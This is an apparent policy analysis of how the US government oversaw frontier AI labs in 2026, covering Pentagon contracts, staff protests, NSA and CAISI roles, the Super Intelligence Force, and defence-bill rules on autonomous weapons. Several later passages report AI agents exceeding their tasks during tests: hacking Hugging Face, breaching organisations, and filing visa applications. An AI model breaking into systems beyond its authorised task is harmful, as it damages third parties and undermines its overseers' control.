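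The contract's published clauses also do not specify whether OpenAI's filter or the permission for "all lawful purposes" takes precedence when the filter blocks something the law allows. Hegseth's January strategy suggests that the Pentagon would expect the permission to take precedence. Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that the government would tolerate filters that annoyed it if the models were good, so the safeguard may last only while OpenAI's models are better than its competitors'.

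Going to court would usually be too slow. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier normally has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later. Tillipman notes that if these deals are "other transactions", that procedure applies only if the parties wrote it into the agreement. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a breach, but by then the Pentagon would already have done what the contract forbade. Termination might not work in wartime either, since The Washington Post reported that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

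### Staff protests

On 26 February, the day before OpenAI's deal, employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter supporting Anthropic's position and urging their own executives to resist the Pentagon. Hundreds signed it. After the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, Claude became the top free app in Apple's App Store, and at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned.

OpenAI amended the contract three days after signing it. Staff pressure probably contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the boycott, which directly threatened the company's income. The Pentagon also had a reason to be flexible with OpenAI, because it had just ordered out its main supplier for classified work.

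At Google, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter on 27 April asking him to refuse classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warnings that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Google still signed a contract for such work that week, and it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces.

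An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that signatures later reached about 1,000. Nearly 4,000 people had signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, when Alphabet had fewer than half as many employees as in 2026. The share of employees who signed therefore fell from almost 5 per cent to roughly 0.5 per cent. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, publicly called the agreement "shameful" after trying for two months to prevent it.

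Secrecy partly explains the smaller number. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. In 2018, staff learned what Maven did and had months to organise before Google decided whether to renew the contract. In 2026, the letter appeared only days before the agreement, the details of which were classified.

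Employees had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, blamed layoffs and executives' belief that AI might replace engineers. Leading AI researchers were still scarce, but those who wanted to avoid these terms had fewer employers to choose from. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the terms too, and even Anthropic supported most military work.

The larger difference was probably that refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google gave up the $9 million Maven contract and the Pentagon found someone else. In 2026 executives had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor. Staff can still make it harder for a company to accept military work, but the government's pressure outweighed theirs here. Google also had more to lose, because it sold far more to the government than it had eight years earlier. The protesters also asked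 for more than in 2018. Maven was a single project with an end date, whereas refusing classified work would have closed a whole market to Google's main AI product.

By May, the DeepMind researcher had the modest aim of getting Google's leaders to commit to more transparency. He worried most about the precedent companies would set by handing over today's models with few conditions, because they might find it very hard to add conditions when the models can do much more.

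### Boards, trusts and shareholders

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations, a legal form meant to protect a public purpose from commercial pressure. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated benefit to society. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic refused them, so the legal form does not by itself explain either decision. Staff and the public cannot directly enforce the purpose, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for neglecting it.

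A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Its safety and security committee, which Paul Nakasone joined in 2024, can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, but selling an existing model to a new customer may not need the committee's approval. OpenAI's published account of the agreement does not mention a decision by the board, the committee or the foundation. Altman announced and defended the deal, and also announced its amendment.

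Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the company's directors and was designed to elect a majority. Its influence is slow because it can replace directors, who oversee the chief executive, but does not run negotiations. Amodei dealt with the Pentagon himself and published the refusal in his own name.

Anthropic's investors tried to bring the two sides together. Amodei talked to Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq looked for contacts in the Trump administration. One person briefed on the talks told Reuters that the company had "an ego and diplomacy problem". Amodei kept the limits. The trust may have made it easier for him to resist investors. He also had a commercial reason, since giving in would have alienated employees and the many customers who had just signed up because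 of the company's stance.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no comparable trust or public-benefit status. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry just over half the votes, so other shareholders cannot force a change in military policy without them.

In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. Two months later, it agreed to supply Gemini for classified work. Reviewers could judge the drone swarm by its purpose, but the Pentagon will choose most of Gemini's military uses after delivery and run them on networks that most Google staff cannot see.

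## Who in the US government oversees frontier AI, October 2024 to December 2026

In October 2024, President Biden gave a civilian office most of the work of examining new AI models before their release. Two years later, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decided which models were capable enough at hacking to need special care, and the head of the intelligence services chaired the president's task force on AI. Neither role included the power to stop a lab from releasing a model.

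### A civilian office as first contact

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 made the AI Safety Institute the industry's "primary port of contact" in government, according to a White House summary. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

The White House memorandum divided the tests among agencies by subject and secrecy. The institute led unclassified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, or behave dangerously on its own. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear knowledge. Other agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days. If a model seemed likely to endanger the public, the institute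 would normally be the one to tell the lab.

The NSA already helped with testing, but a civilian institute collected the results and dealt with the companies. Labs took part voluntarily. The institute had no say over models that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency wanted for its own use, because those agencies ran their own checks.

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which concentrated on hacking, biological and chemical risks and on foreign AI. That September it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Rivalry with China had changed what this civilian office worked on, but had not moved the work to a defence institution.

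The labs kept cooperating with CAISI. In May 2026 NIST announced, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release and to do joint research with it. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI now had agreements with five major American developers.

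### The two directives of June 2026

Within weeks Trump signed two directives that gave security agencies a larger role. The executive order of 2 June is mainly about cyberattacks. The memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, is about defence and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. The table shows the main deadlines, with dates counted from the day Trump signed each directive.

| Directive | Task | Who leads | Due |
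|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Protect civilian federal computers, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI security tools | Homeland Security | 2 July |
| Order of 2 June | Set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Order of 2 June | Create secret tests of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for sharing new models | Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security | 1 August |
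| NSPM-11 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | 3 September |
| NSPM-11 | Plan secure computing centres and a test range for military and intelligence AI | The president's science adviser and the White House budget office | 3 September |
| NSPM-11 | Buy the newest models faster, from several suppliers | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | 3 October |
| NSPM-11 | Help willing labs protect their technology from theft | The Pentagon, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA | 3 October |

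The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) introduces the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking ability exceeds a secret threshold. The three lead departments design the tests in consultation with the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, and others. The NSA director then decides which models count as covered. The officials he must consult about that decision include no one from Commerce.

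Suppose a lab plans to give a covered model to a few banks on 31 October so they can look for weaknesses in their software. Under the voluntary scheme, the lab could let the government use the model from 1 October, and the two would choose the banks together. The order rules out using its section on the scheme to create a compulsory licence, so the lab could skip the process without violating the order. It might still hesitate, because the government is a large customer and recently tried to exclude Anthropic.

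The title of the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* fairly describes the NSA's new role, but two of the three lead departments are civilian, and the Treasury runs the clearinghouse. The order also covers only hacking and does not transfer CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks to anyone else.

Secrecy may matter more than which departments are involved. The government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab could learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why. University researchers probably won't be able to check whether the threshold is sensible.

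The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to 15 senior officials, but not to the commerce secretary. It also rescinded Biden's memorandum, which contained the presidential instruction making the civilian institute, now called CAISI, the labs' main contact in government. It did not cancel CAISI's agreements with the labs, but those agreements now depend on the Commerce Department's priorities and the companies' willingness to continue.

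Most of NSPM-11 concerns the labs as suppliers, and it turns the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. If a supplier repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, the Pentagon and intelligence chiefs must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to test a model or share information about threats. The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos seems to qualify for such an exception.

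This policy could also cause problems for labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's filters, for example, arguably "prevent use" of the system. The Pentagon could argue that the filters are allowed, either because refusing one request does not disable a model or because the Pentagon had agreed to them. But officials can now cite a presidential instruction if they want OpenAI to remove the filters.

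Anthropic had worried that the Pentagon could loosen its directive on autonomous weapons. In NSPM-11, the president then ordered that the directive be revised within 90 days and reviewed every year. Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the revision might radically change the American approach to AI in war, but NSPM-11 does not require looser rules. It calls for systems that respect the chain of command and can be monitored and corrected.

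EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to privacy and civil liberties. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this would not stop the lawful analysis of purchased data that Anthropic objected to.

The memorandum could also bring security agencies closer to the labs' daily work. It offers labs shared intelligence, joint attack exercises, better protection for data centres and help with vetting staff. The labs can decline, but if they accept, the agencies could gain some influence over whom they hire. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also describes a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on, a new version of the Army's plan to use technology executives part-time.

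The NSA can give orders inside the government. A third directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), lets the NSA director send emergency instructions to any agency whose national security systems face a serious threat, including systems run by contractors. If hackers tampered with a lab's model on such a system, the NSA could tell the agency to disconnect it. But NSPM-12 largely restates a role the NSA director already had. It also moves the NSA's standing directives to a committee where the Pentagon, the intelligence director and the White House budget office also have seats.

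### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its name reflects an executive order he had signed five days earlier, directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order contains no claim that any lab had built a superhuman system.

Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* sets out the careers of the four leaders.

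| Leader | Government post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, then a senior federal prosecutor |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice-chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law | Lawyer in the Senate and for the state of Virginia |
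| Emil Michael, vice-chair | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor, vice-chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staffing | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

According to the Hindustan Times, the reported charter also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, among the outside participants. The force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It is to study risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, along with biosecurity, civil liberties and the harm that too much regulation could do.

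The force can recommend measures, but nothing published so far lets it impose them. Trump's announcement mentioned no powers, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies had signed on 29 September. Some members have powers through their other jobs.

| Body | What it can order | What it can only request or recommend |
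|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nothing | That labs submit models for testing |
| NSA director | Emergency steps by agencies to protect national security systems | That labs share covered models before release |
| The Pentagon and intelligence agencies | The end of a supplier's contract | That labs accept help with security |
| FTC | That companies hand over documents, and it can sue them for deceptive or unfair conduct | Policy, through Ferguson's place on the force |
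| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing | New rules or laws, in its report to the president |

Of the four leaders, Ferguson has the clearest legal power over a lab's ordinary business, while Michael has power because his department is a customer.

The line between advice and orders is less clear in practice. In an interview on 17 October, Clayton said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there," he said, and help the affected organisations repair their systems (MeriTalk, 2026). He did not cite a law that required Anthropic to comply. A lab with government contracts has good reasons to cooperate with the director of national intelligence, but a foreign developer or a small company might ignore him.

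Clayton wants a more formal system. He said the force was considering whether to make labs report incidents, and that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Existing powers may be enough for part of such a system. A general reporting duty would probably need a law, and El Cronista notes that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

### Is it a security takeover?

Clayton's background as an intelligence chief is unusual for this job, in which he would lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held the post before him. Two of the four leaders come from defence institutions, and one of them, Michael, wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which was in charge of the government's contact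 with the labs two years earlier.

Clayton, however, became intelligence director only on 3 August 2026, after years in financial regulation and law. He has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models because they worked with the companies they supervised to develop ways of measuring risk. That approach would keep AI development in private hands and give the government regular access to information about it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) even describes the intelligence director and the FTC chairman, Ferguson, as heading the force together, although the reported charter makes Ferguson a vice-chair.

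Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, not to the Pentagon. Its task includes talking to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Kupor and Michael both came to government from the technology industry, so critics could equally worry that the force will be too close to AI companies.

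Clayton's background still offers less protection than a civilian post would. If he leaves, the next intelligence director may have spent a career in espionage and could take over the force. The staff who brief him on AI are also used to secrecy and foreign threats. For now, his appointment looks more like the choice of a lawyer the president trusts than a transfer of AI policy to the intelligence services, but it makes such a transfer easier later.

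Democrats in Congress had other concerns. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a lasting strategy approved by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

### Security risks without a foreign rival

A model that is good at finding flaws in software is dangerous whoever uses it. Criminals could use one to attack a hospital, and a lab's own agents could do the same if they misunderstood a task. The government would want hacking experts to examine such models even if China had no AI industry, and the NSA employs many such experts.

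The timing of the June order fits this explanation, since Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at hacking, in April. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration, in which concern that advanced models could greatly speed up cyberattacks competed with other priorities. The order calls for protecting American technology from "adversaries" but does not name China. It also directs the attorney general to prosecute anyone who uses AI to break into computers. NSPM-11 puts more weight on rivalry, stating that competitors were fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it does not name them either.

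In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These disclosures came after the June directives, but they help explain why Clayton made incident reporting a priority in October. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of models that hack websites.

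This reason explains why the government wanted hacking experts involved, but not why the NSA director should make the final decision. CAISI already tested for cyber risks, and Homeland Security's civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency protects most government networks. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with secret hacking methods that the civilian agencies may not know about. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want early access to a powerful model for its own operations as well as for defence. Rivalry is therefore hard to separate completely from the cyber risk, and Clayton has linked AI to competition between countries. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026).

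### The agreement to talk with China

If rivalry with China were the only reason security agencies were put in charge of frontier AI, better relations should reduce their role. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, according to Axios. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

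Nine days after the American announcement, Trump put his intelligence director in charge of the task force. This is only weak evidence against the idea that lower tension returns AI to civilian hands. Trump had first said he would create the force about a month before he named its leaders, which was before the agreement with Xi, and nine days is little time for a government to reconsider who runs its AI policy.

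The agreement also did little to change the risks each side faced. In the Stag Hunt, talks help only if they make each government more confident that the other will hold back. An incident channel can stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it does not let either side inspect the other's military AI, or commit either to limits. A verified agreement would be a much better test of whether officials were protecting their own authority. Even then, the NSA could reasonably keep testing models for hacking ability, because criminals and runaway agents would still be a danger, so its continued role would not by itself prove that they were. It would be stronger evidence if security agencies also kept tasks that had little to do with cyber risk, such as leading economic policy on AI.

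### The defence authorisation bill

Every year Congress writes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon but does not supply the money. On 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for fiscal 2027 with rules on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main ones:

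- People have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control.
- The system has to keep records of the data and logic it used to choose targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office has to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- The Pentagon has to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

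The committee also wrote the existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into the bill. If that became law, the Pentagon could no longer remove the requirement by rewriting its directive. OpenAI's contractual ban on independently directing weapons would become more durable, because it depends on rules that require human control. But a lawyer could argue that human judgment is a weaker requirement than human control. The bill adds practical conditions but does not fully settle how much judgment is appropriate. In places, it also requires weapons to follow Pentagon policy, which the department can still change.

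These rules would regulate autonomous weapons without discouraging their use. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its nuclear rule covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also wanted to include. The testing office would get more work in a year when the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

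The text closely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. Support from both parties makes the text more likely to survive. But its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. Anthropic had insisted on limits for both weapons and surveillance, and the committee did much more about weapons.

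The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents and security flaws, and a framework for getting new models onto military platforms faster. The full House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, with an amendment to make "Department of War" the Pentagon's legal name.

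Senate Democrats blocked a bill that contained AI rules their own leaders had written. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the war with Iran and the bill's total cost. He did not cite the AI provisions. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, places the bills in a year of public disputes between Congress and the Pentagon.

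*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the Indo-Pacific proposals in the House bill and the Senate committee's draft in mid-October, when the two were still separate. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorisation act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The autonomous weapons rules then had no legal force, and whether they survived depended on talks between the two chambers. In several recent years, committee leaders have agreed on a final text without the full Senate first passing its own version, so a small group of legislators could keep, weaken or drop the rules in private. If Congress does not finish before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill expires and the next Congress has to start again.

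### What the new majorities can change

Democratic majorities in Congress from January 2027 will change oversight faster than they change the law. The majority party chooses committee chairs, who call hearings and can demand documents. As a member of the minority, Senator Elizabeth Warren could not compel the Pentagon to answer her July letter about its AI contracts. A committee could subpoena the contracts and review the secret ones in private. It could also ask the NSA how it chose its threshold for covered models and whether CAISI influenced the decision.

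The majorities can also use spending to influence what the agencies do. Congress could give CAISI more money and staff, or bar the Pentagon from funding a particular use of AI. Reconciliation needs a majority in each chamber, so Republicans will now need Democratic votes to pass the AI Arsenal that way.

Changing the directives is harder. Trump can keep his June orders in force without asking Congress. A law that moved the decision on covered models back to Commerce would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. So would an amendment to the law behind Anthropic's exclusion that limited the word "manipulate" to covert or hostile acts. Democrats could improve their chances by putting such measures in the next defence act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump did veto one in December 2020, but Congress overrode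 him within days.

Some Democrats do not want to reduce the military's use of AI. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, voted for the committee's bill, and Reed and Coons wrote rules that allow autonomous weapons. Their proposals would give Congress and military commanders more control over how the Pentagon uses AI, but still let the Pentagon use much more of it. Trahan's demand for a strategy approved by Congress could have a greater effect on the civilian side, because it would let Congress decide which agency is in charge. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report about a month after the new Congress meets, and that Congress will have to approve any recommendation that requires a law.
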